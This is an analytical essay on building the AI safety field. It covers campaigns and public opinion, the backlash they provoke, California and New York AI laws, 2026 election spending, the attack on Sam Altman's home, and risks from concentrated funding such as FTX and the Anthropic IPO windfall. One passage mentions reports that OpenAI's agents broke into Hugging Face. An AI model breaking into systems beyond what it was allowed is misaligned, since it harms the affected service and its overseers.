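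Books can change careers, but they often take years to do so. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Apollo Research's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. He didn't begin AI safety research until 2022, so a campaigner counting results after twelve months would have missed him. The book may have helped, but so did a grant to start that research and a later MATS fellowship.

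Coefficient Giving's 2023 career survey was done before *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky's bestseller came out, so it can't show whether either has brought people into the field. That makes it too early to dismiss the recent campaigns as a source of recruits.

### Did the campaigns change public opinion?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns mainly through traditional media, surveyed people who saw its articles or videos to find out how many changed their minds about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's analysis, the Observatory's founder reported that 22% of people on average changed their minds lastingly, and that the group had persuaded about 1.8 million people in total.

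The total implies an audience of about eight million. The founder warned that this may be too high, because it relies mostly on circulation figures. People who buy a newspaper often skip articles, while survey participants have a reason to read what they are given.

Some people also change their answers because a researcher asks the same question again or because they have just been reminded of AI. A randomised experiment can allow for this by showing some people the article and others an unrelated one. If 22% of the people who read about AI risk changed their minds but 10% of the others did too, the article would have persuaded only about 12%. Researchers would still have to ask again months later, since opinions often drift back.

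People who are persuaded that AI could cause human extinction may still care more about their jobs. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which extinction ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. AI itself is unpopular. In an NBC News poll, American voters viewed it less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Yet a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office, with Soares among the campaigners, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

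The campaigns have probably had little influence on most people's objections to AI. People can worry about losing their jobs or about a new data centre near their children's school without having heard of superintelligence. Some campaigners want to build alliances around those concerns, which could win support for regulation without persuading anyone that AI could cause human extinction.

Polls over time are also hard to interpret. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% did by August 2023. The open letter and the extinction statement came out between those surveys, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. The share was 50% in June 2025, so neither *Situational Awareness* nor the first two months of *AI 2027* made a visible difference. They could still have persuaded a few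 officials or researchers, too few to affect a national poll.

By 2026, accidents may also have raised public concern about AI, which makes the effect of campaigns harder to measure. Suppose someone watched the *AI 2027* video in 2025, forgot most of it, and then read that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. She might have taken the news seriously because of the video, or the news might have frightened her just as much without it. She could truthfully tell a pollster that she was worried, but she might not know how much of the worry came from the video.

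## When do campaigns provoke a backlash?

A campaign that persuades people also gives its opponents a reason to organise, and they may raise money to defeat its policies. Established experts may dismiss the people running it, and someone on its fringe may do something that discredits the rest. A hostile reaction doesn't prove that the campaign has backfired, since its policies can become law despite fierce opposition.

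### The case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, predicted this kind of reaction in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. The essay came out in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Some people in the field had lost faith in quietly persuading officials and wanted to organise voters instead. Leicht thought a voter movement would endanger AI safety's two best assets, which were genuine public support for regulating AI and experts whom policymakers trusted.

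His main example is a US Senate vote that summer. Republicans had proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached the senators through the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If AI safety donors had first paid organisers to stir up conservative voters, supporters of the moratorium could have called the opposition astroturf, meaning fake grassroots support. Leicht says senior officials already watch where AI safety groups get their money and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the big funders.

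People who want a movement argue that public support matters at elections, whoever organised it. One reply is that politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what many more people think. Suppose a senator gets 5,000 calls and assumes that each caller speaks for 100 quieter voters, or 500,000 in total. A campaign then recruits another 5,000 callers, the press finds out who paid for it, and the senator decides that each caller speaks for only 20 voters. She now has twice as many calls but thinks only 200,000 voters care. In this example, the campaign backfires if the news makes her discount each call by more than half.

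Leicht also expects a movement's mistakes to hurt the experts. Radicals sometimes help moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. If protesters demand a ban on powerful AI, a bill that only makes companies publish their safety plans can look like a sensible compromise. Leicht summarizes the research as showing that this works as long as people see the moderates as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubts people would see them that way in AI safety, because the same donors may fund both and few outsiders know the field well enough to tell a policy researcher from a protester. The field's reputation had already suffered from its ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, and protests are designed to attract attention.

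Mass movements are also much slower than experts to drop an outdated proposal. If campaigners had built a movement around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, its demand would now be unworkable, and members might see any change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no similar way to measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects a movement to drift towards causes with more visible victories, such as general hostility to technology companies.

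He would rather have several narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. If a group like that embarrasses itself, fewer people will blame AI safety as a whole.

### The case for building a coalition first

An essay in Transformer argues nearly the opposite, that the field warned about AI before building a coalition broad enough to turn people's fear and anger into political action. For years its members mostly talked to researchers, executives and officials, partly because they worried that publicity would start a race, while industry lobbyists and populist politicians talked to everyone else. Some insiders agree. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts what mistakes the movement had made, one of the most common answers was that it relied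 on overly theoretical arguments.

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that the law will reflect whichever organised groups turn up. If he is right, popular politics will shape AI law even if the AI safety field stays out of it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests uniting people around the danger of concentrated power, and meeting them at town halls, unions and churches. That would take a lot of work because, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, there is little cohesion between Hollywood writers striking over AI, people protesting against a local data centre and researchers writing about the singularity.

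Leicht's narrow groups could be the members of McCoy's coalition, so the two disagree mainly about who should organise them. Leicht wants AI safety funders to keep their distance, while McCoy thinks the field's concerns will disappear from the law if they do.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The field's best-known political defeat came before either essay. In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, whose sponsors included Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin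 Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it applied to large models even when people used them for harmless tasks, and left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, the next year, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The biggest developers now have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York settled the final text in 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

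Campaigners also faced legal pressure. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was backing its critics. Encode said Musk hadn't funded it. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, demanding his private messages with California legislators and others. He accused OpenAI of intimidation. Answering such a subpoena can take a small group weeks, whatever the company's motive. The subpoenas didn't stop California's SB 53, which became law soon afterwards.

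### Political money in 2026

The industry's most expensive response was to spend money on elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money directly to candidates. In August 2025 investors and an OpenAI executive launched a network of them called Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, supported stricter rules. These are the results that NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives for the November 2026 elections:

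| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Main backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

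Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many ran in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how safe seats distort the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that backs 40 certain winners and loses seven of eight close races can still report 41 wins out of 48.

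White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* reports that the side backed by the crypto and AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. But that count covers both industries, and crypto groups alone had spent $64 million on an Ohio Senate race that their candidate lost, so it is much better evidence about crypto's influence than about AI's.

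Bores, the state assembly member who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June even though the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one attacking him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis in The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on his race. Other politicians could see that writing an AI law might make them a target.

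Beating Bores also hurt Leading the Future, the network that opposed him. NDTV Profit reports that his defeat mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation to the network after an outcry from OpenAI's employees. That donation was three times what the network had spent against Bores. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he wouldn't give again.

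Both networks then largely stayed out of close general-election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, attributes it to Leading the Future's belief that money went further in primaries. Both explanations could be true. The exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million backing the Republican, who lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

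*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the election as a rebuke to the AI industry. Several winning Democrats had campaigned against data centres, and Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, who had promoted AI regulation in Colorado. But Democrats did well across the country, and in such a year almost any position their candidates share will look popular. The legislators who wrote the two state laws may have won because they were Democrats.

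The results offer some support for both Leicht and McCoy. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which suggests that ordinary grievances can produce political action much faster than arguments about superintelligence. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes that anger more to electricity bills than to abstract fears. A city that refuses a data centre may protect its residents' bills, but if the company builds the same one elsewhere, the risks AI safety groups care about remain. Still, at least one politician appealed to both worries at once. Georgia senator Jon Ossoff used his victory speech to attack executives who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause extinction.

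### Would the industry have fought anyway?

Companies have a reason to oppose expensive rules, whoever proposes them. Fairshake spent about three times as much as Leading the Future in 2026, although nobody was campaigning to persuade the public that cryptocurrency could cause human extinction. Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's methods. It launched before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, so the book can't have caused the launch.

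The two California bills suggest that the industry was reacting mainly to the burden on companies rather than to the campaigners. Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode sponsored both. The first, SB 1047, would have exposed companies to audits and lawsuits, and the industry fought it hard. The second cost companies much less, Anthropic endorsed it, and it became law. The comparison isn't clean, because Newsom had commissioned an expert report between the two bills, and it recommended more transparency. Some opponents of SB 1047 also attacked its supporters as doomers with ties to effective altruism, so dislike of the campaigners probably added to the opposition.

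Cost and campaigning aren't entirely separate causes, though, since without campaigners there might have been no bill for the industry to oppose. But any campaign for effective rules will provoke that kind of opposition, and campaigners could avoid it only by asking for nothing that costs companies money. They have more control over the opposition Leicht describes, which comes from how they raise money, whom they work with and what they say.

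So far the state campaigns don't seem to have backfired, since California and New York have laws they didn't have before. That could change in Congress, where the industry wants a single national framework that overrides state laws. If Congress only overrode those two laws, campaigners would be roughly back where they started. They would be worse off if the fights over those laws also led Congress to stop states from passing stricter ones after a future accident.

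It is hard to predict which way members of Congress will go. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he ended up favouring state rules that its donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members will fear voters more than the industry's money. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Leading the Future may need to persuade only a minority of senators to block one.

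### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Authorities say that less than an hour later a 20-year-old man from Texas went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an AP story, reports that nobody was hurt at either place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, reports that someone also fired shots at the house within three days of the first attack. Police arrested two people over the shooting, and Transformer says they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

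Prosecutors charged the man from Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty in May. He also faces federal charges. His writings described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings cited in AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender said he had been advocating peaceful measures against that danger, and attributed what happened to a mental health crisis. The district attorney called it a targeted attack. His lawyers have asked the state court to divert him to mental health treatment, according to SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). In July a judge set the date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

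Campaign groups condemned the attack quickly. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) rejects all violence, intimidation and harassment. The group said the suspect had joined its public online forum about two years earlier but had no role in the organisation. None of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence, but one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Common Dreams reported that Stop AI, a separate group, said he had never been associated with it as far as it knew. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, said violence had no place in the debate.

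Even so, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that some people online called him a PauseAI activist and that both groups had to answer questions about him. Leicht had worried about this guilt by association, and a few dozen forum messages were enough to cause it. Lasting political damage is harder to find, and candidates who wanted stricter AI rules did well seven months later. The groups may still have lost some goodwill among officials because of the attack, which election results would not show.

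The Center for AI Safety had already tried to distance itself from violent language. It parted with John Sherman, a video producer, just over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down AI development. If Leicht is right that radicals help only when people can tell them from moderates, the centre was sensible to act fast, though it lost a spokesman who knew how to talk to people outside the field.

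Transformer's essay suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of frightening people without giving them anything political to do. Nobody has established that in this case, and the man hasn't been tried. The essay also argues that warnings of catastrophe don't reliably radicalise people, because decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence one might expect if they did. That is somewhat reassuring, but climate campaigners usually describe damage that builds up over decades and has millions of causes, while some AI campaigners say that a handful of companies could kill everyone within a few years. A closer comparison would be a movement with equally urgent warnings and equally obvious targets.

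### Cryonics, nanotechnology and hostile scientists

Other young fields have also sought publicity early and annoyed experts in neighboring fields. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) covers two that grew unusually slowly. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Only about 250 people had been preserved since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom, and its supporters had been promoting it since the 1980s without attracting much money or scientific interest.

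In both fields, advocates courted the general public before doing much technical work, and got plenty of media attention. This irritated scientists in the neighbouring fields of cryobiology and chemistry, who thought that ideas with little evidence were getting more attention than real research. Some also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made this worse by speaking dismissively about the scientists they most needed to recruit.

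The scientists then worked to keep them out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, and changed the rules of professional societies to exclude them. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. When the US government started funding nanotechnology on a large scale, most of the work was in ordinary chemistry and materials science, and Eric Drexler, who had founded the original field, had little part in it.

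Muehlhauser is very unsure whether any of this mattered. Both fields may have stayed small simply because scientists doubted that anyone could revive a frozen body or build the tiny machines. His account of the hostility to cryonics also relies on a cryonicist, who had reason to blame the scientists. The cases suggest a way that early publicity could slow a field down, but we can't infer from them how often it does or by how much.

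AI safety resembles these fields in some ways. It had famous books and alarming predictions before it had many experiments, and some of its advocates have been scornful of mainstream AI researchers. But it has since grown and gained a place in mainstream AI research. Leading conferences publish hundreds of safety papers a year, and frontier AI companies hire safety researchers, while cryobiologists didn't offer cryonicists jobs. Many people also find AI safety's main premise easier to believe now than in 2010, because they can use capable AI systems themselves, whereas nobody has revived a person from cryonic preservation.

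The opponents also have different financial stakes. A cryobiologist lost little money if someone froze a body, but an AI company could lose a great deal from a strict law. More technical papers might win over sceptical scientists without reducing the industry's opposition.

Muehlhauser also studied bioethics, a field that succeeded even though many doctors resented it. From the 1960s, philosophers and theologians started to specialise in medical ethics, which doctors had mostly neglected. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these bioethicists had done enough work to be accepted as the experts, and they had a lasting influence on the law. They needed only about $10 million to $20 million from early funders, though Muehlhauser thinks they were also lucky. AI safety researchers could have similar luck if an accident makes politicians want rules quickly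 and the researchers have already written some that work.

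## What happens when a field depends on a few very rich backers?

A single billionaire could easily have paid the $10 million to $20 million that bioethics needed from its early funders, so winning over one very rich person can look like the strongest leverage of all. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, a donor who gives $100 million a year can pay for 500 of them. Spending a year courting that donor, with only a 2% chance of success, would add ten researchers on average for as long as the donor keeps giving. By comparison, the training course in the earlier example produced eight years of research in total.

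But one person then decides what happens to all 500 jobs. He may agree that AI is dangerous and pursue a different remedy, as Elon Musk did when he helped found OpenAI. He may lose his money. Even if he keeps paying, the people he supports may stop criticising him or the company that made him rich.

Having more donors mainly protects a field against sudden collapse. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of stopping next year. On average, the field would lose 10% of its income however many donors it has. With one donor, it has a 10% chance of losing everything. With ten equal donors, the chance of losing more than half is about 1 in 7,000, assuming they would stop for unrelated reasons.

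### Sam Bankman-Fried's money

Sam Bankman-Fried made his fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of effective altruism's main backers. His money reached AI safety through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* lists five people who ran the fund, including William MacAskill, one of the philosophers behind effective altruism, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*.

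The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps $1 billion. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). By September it said it had awarded $160 million (Fortune, 2022). Awards aren't the same as payments, and the EA Forum page puts the fund's grants at only around $100 million. Only part of this went to AI safety. For example, one $10 million award went to a start-up working on a COVID vaccine.

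FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned grantees that it probably couldn't honour its commitments. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

The grantees who suffered most had no other funding. Some researchers had to abandon their PhDs, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, which summarises a PYMNTS article. The investigative newsroom ProPublica also learned that two years of payments from another Bankman-Fried foundation were on hold, but the newsroom's leaders told staff they would continue the work with other money. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help affected individuals change their career plans, and made separate grants to organisations.

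FTX's bankruptcy also threatened money that grantees had already received. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* mentions clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators recover past payments. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* claims that the Alignment Research Center voluntarily returned $1.25 million and that FTX's administrators investigated $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, but the site's own fact-check found that the source it cited supports neither claim.

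The Future Fund probably did some good while it lasted. Seven people in Coefficient Giving's 2023 career survey named it as an influence, one more than named MATS. They answered after the collapse, when few people had a reason to exaggerate the fund's influence.

### Fraud and dependence

The PhD students lost their grants because they depended on one source of money. They would still have lost them if Bankman-Fried had been honest and a fall in cryptocurrency prices had ruined him. The fraud caused his customers' losses, the field's embarrassment over its benefactor, and most of the trouble over returning money. If he had committed the same fraud while supplying only 2% of the field's money, few researchers would have been stranded, but his customers would have lost just as much and the field would still have been embarrassed.

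Dependence on Bankman-Fried probably made the damage to the field's reputation worse. Few people blame a charity for one small donor's crimes, but MacAskill was a public face of effective altruism and had helped to run Bankman-Fried's fund. The movement asked people to give carefully, yet its most famous donor spent money on private jets and a penthouse in the Bahamas.

Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that effective altruism's ideas are regaining popularity in the technology industry. The head of one animal welfare charity told him that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Avoiding this reliance has been difficult in AI safety.

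### The largest remaining funder

When one of two big donors disappears, a field becomes more dependent on the other. If two donors each give $100 million a year and everyone else together gives $20 million, each big donor supplies 45% of the total. If one goes bankrupt, the other's share rises to 83% even though it gives the same amount as before.

Coefficient Giving is now the biggest grantmaker in AI safety. Its biggest funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2025 it said it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Calculating that share would require a reliable total for all AI safety philanthropy. Pollard reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that includes global health, animal welfare and other causes.

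Concentrated funding also makes it harder to find independent evidence about what works. Coefficient ran the largest survey of what brings people into the field, and its grantee MATS publishes most of the figures on what fellows do next. Even Transformer, which has reported on the concentration, gets most of its money from Coefficient. The evidence may still be right, but few people without a financial connection to the funder have the data to check it.

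Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The non-profit will presumably still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

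A rejected application is weak evidence of such a motive anyway. A grantmaker that agrees with Leicht that a popular movement would do harm could turn PauseAI down for that reason. If the field had ten funders of similar size, Elmore could apply to the other nine after a rejection, and one funder's bad judgement wouldn't matter much. But when one funder is much bigger than the rest, a group it misjudges may never grow.

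### The Anthropic windfall

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its founders and staff have promised to give away much of their wealth. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares, including those in a new company fund, will go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at that valuation.

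| Source of money | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The seven co-founders |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | The employees |
| Anthropic's matching donations | $53 billion | The employees |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic |

Pollard gives the estimate for the co-founders, and the others come from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch. The estimates use different share prices, so they don't add up exactly. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. If an employee donates $1 million in shares, Anthropic adds $3 million for long-serving employees and $1 million for newer ones.

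Just 1% of the co-founders' pledge would transform AI safety. That is $1.1 billion, more than seven times what Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to effective altruist and AI safety groups, but many of those groups work on problems other than AI safety. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes philanthropies seeking money from AI workers for causes that most donors overlook, such as wild animal welfare.

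Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety. The company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests using the fund for large gifts to traditional non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic keeps its own safety research outside the fund. It says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but it owns the fund outright and hasn't yet explained who will govern it.

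The fund starts with 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the 5% is worth $75 billion. If the value rose to $2.25 trillion and the board added the extra shares, the fund would have about $158 billion. Anyone hoping for a grant from it therefore has a strong interest in Anthropic's growth.

The situation differs from FTX because Anthropic sells real products and thousands of its employees can give independently. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens and has written about the windfall, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. But shares that the donors hadn't yet given would lose their value. These donors all own shares in the same company, so they would run short of money together and protect the field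 less than ten unrelated donors would.

Anthropic seems to have worried about a similar problem among its staff. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. AI safety groups could ask themselves the same question. If Anthropic stopped building AI because it was too dangerous, as some of them want, they would lose what may soon be their largest source of money.

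### Who pays the people who check the companies?

Anthropic's safety policy recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version, has pointed out that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to do these reviews. He works at Anthropic, co-founded the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

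The biggest potential donors at Anthropic also run the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect most of the board. The trust limits the founders' power over Anthropic, but it doesn't protect a reviewer who hopes for a donation from them.

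Non-profits handle the conflict in different ways. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on donations from the companies' employees.

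A strict donor policy is easiest to apply when a named donor gives directly, and harder when employees give through a pooled fund and a grantmaker chooses the recipients. Pooling gives the recipient some protection, since no single donor can easily punish it for an unwelcome report. But if most of the pool comes from Anthropic's staff, everyone involved still knows that the recipient's salaries depend on those employees' wealth.

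Companies also pay for safety research directly. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, bringing the fund's total to more than £27 million. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's money could pay for about six large projects or more than a hundred small ones. OpenAI said the money won't affect how the institute selects projects, according to Business Today.

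It is better for the programme to pick the projects than for OpenAI to do so, and the programme supports work in fields such as economics and cryptography that may not fit any company's plans. However, OpenAI still chose which programme to support, and it can decide not to give again. If the programme already funds work OpenAI likes, OpenAI doesn't need to interfere with the selection. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money, so the programme could survive without it, though with fewer grants.

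The companies' own fellowships have weaker safeguards, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose whom to pay. Anthropic's fellowship is worth about $65,000 to each fellow. The fellows may do excellent research, but someone who hopes to be hired afterwards has little reason to investigate whether the company should build its next model.

### Preparing for more money than the field can use

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected the shortage of money to give way to a shortage of good people and projects. Capacity-building produces both but takes time, so the commenter thought people should start it before the donations arrive. Kaufman similarly reasons that if a lot of money is coming next year, a dollar is worth more to a charity now.

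The anti-poverty charity GiveDirectly has already started preparing for many more recipients. It sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones and sells phones to people who don't have one. It spent months looking for what would slow its expansion, then raised money to build a supply chain for phones. For AI safety, the equivalent constraint is probably the supply of experienced people who can supervise others, which is much harder to increase than the supply of phones.

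Money can also get stuck with the people who give it out:

useful spending = the smallest of the money available, the good projects ready to use it and the grants that funders can judge well

If donations rise from $200 million to $1 billion a year but only $250 million worth of good projects are ready, useful spending rises by just $50 million. If early preparation raises the supply of good projects to $600 million but grantmakers can judge only $300 million worth, useful spending stops at $300 million. The other $300 million worth of projects get nothing, or grantmakers fund them without knowing which are good.

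Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away about $14 million per staff member in 2025. At that rate, spending $1 billion a year would take more than 70 grantmakers, over twice the number who work on AI across Coefficient. The current grantmakers could make larger grants to organisations they already know, but that would do little to find new ideas.

FTX's fund shows that a few people can give money away quickly. It made its 262 grants and investments within about four months of opening, partly by letting outsiders choose some recipients. That speed isn't evidence that the money was well spent. Kumar Garg, who runs the organisation administering OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

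The donations may also arrive late. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put them into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax benefit but may not pay charities until later. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have given away their fortunes, though he expects donors from AI to feel more urgency.

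An organisation that expands before the money arrives can wait only so long:

months it can wait = savings ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

Suppose a group has $4 million in savings and an income of $4 million a year, and it doubles its spending to $8 million a year because it expects new donations. Its savings will last 12 months. If the donations take 18 months to arrive, it will have to cut its spending in half after the first 12, whereas it would still have all its savings if it hadn't grown. Preparing for new donations therefore works better if the group can train managers or plan projects without committing to salaries it can't yet afford.

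Delays in donations also matter more to people who expect dangerous AI soon. Someone who expects AI to outclass the best human researchers in 2028 will see little value in a plan to hire hundreds of junior researchers in 2029. The same money might still pay for policy work or computing power, so a near deadline changes what the field should prepare more than whether it should prepare.

The argument for preparing also assumes donors will pay for whatever turns out to be useful. Transformer predicts that Anthropic's donors will favour testing, alignment research and moderate policy proposals, and give little to groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want AI development to stop. It quotes an Effective Altruism Forum commenter who expected donors inside the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". These donors may also sincerely think the work their company welcomes is the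 most useful.

Suppose the field spends $100 million a year, with $60 million going to work that AI companies welcome and $40 million to work that might slow them down. New donors then add $900 million, 95% of it for the work companies welcome. Funding for work that might slow companies down more than doubles, to $85 million, but its share of the total falls from 40% to 8.5%.

That doesn't necessarily backfire, since the critics have more money than before. It could backfire if better-funded groups hire away the critics' staff, or if officials meet so many company-friendly experts that they stop taking the critics seriously. The public might also trust all of these groups less. The commenter warned that opponents could easily portray organisations with such donors as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

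Existing funders could counteract this by moving their $60 million to the work that Anthropic's donors neglect, which would bring that work's funding to $145 million. Coefficient is the obvious candidate to do this, but it also invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and many of its new donors may work at Anthropic.

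## How can a proposal be tested before it is scaled?

Today, a proposal that Coefficient turns down has few other potential funders. Once thousands of Anthropic employees can give away their shares, good ideas that one grantmaker misjudged will get funded more easily, but so will bad ideas, because each needs only one donor who wrongly likes it.

### The most optimistic group decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people or groups can each take an action that affects everyone, whatever the others think. In the 1850s, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Most didn't, but in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin decided that a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants ruined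 large areas of farmland.

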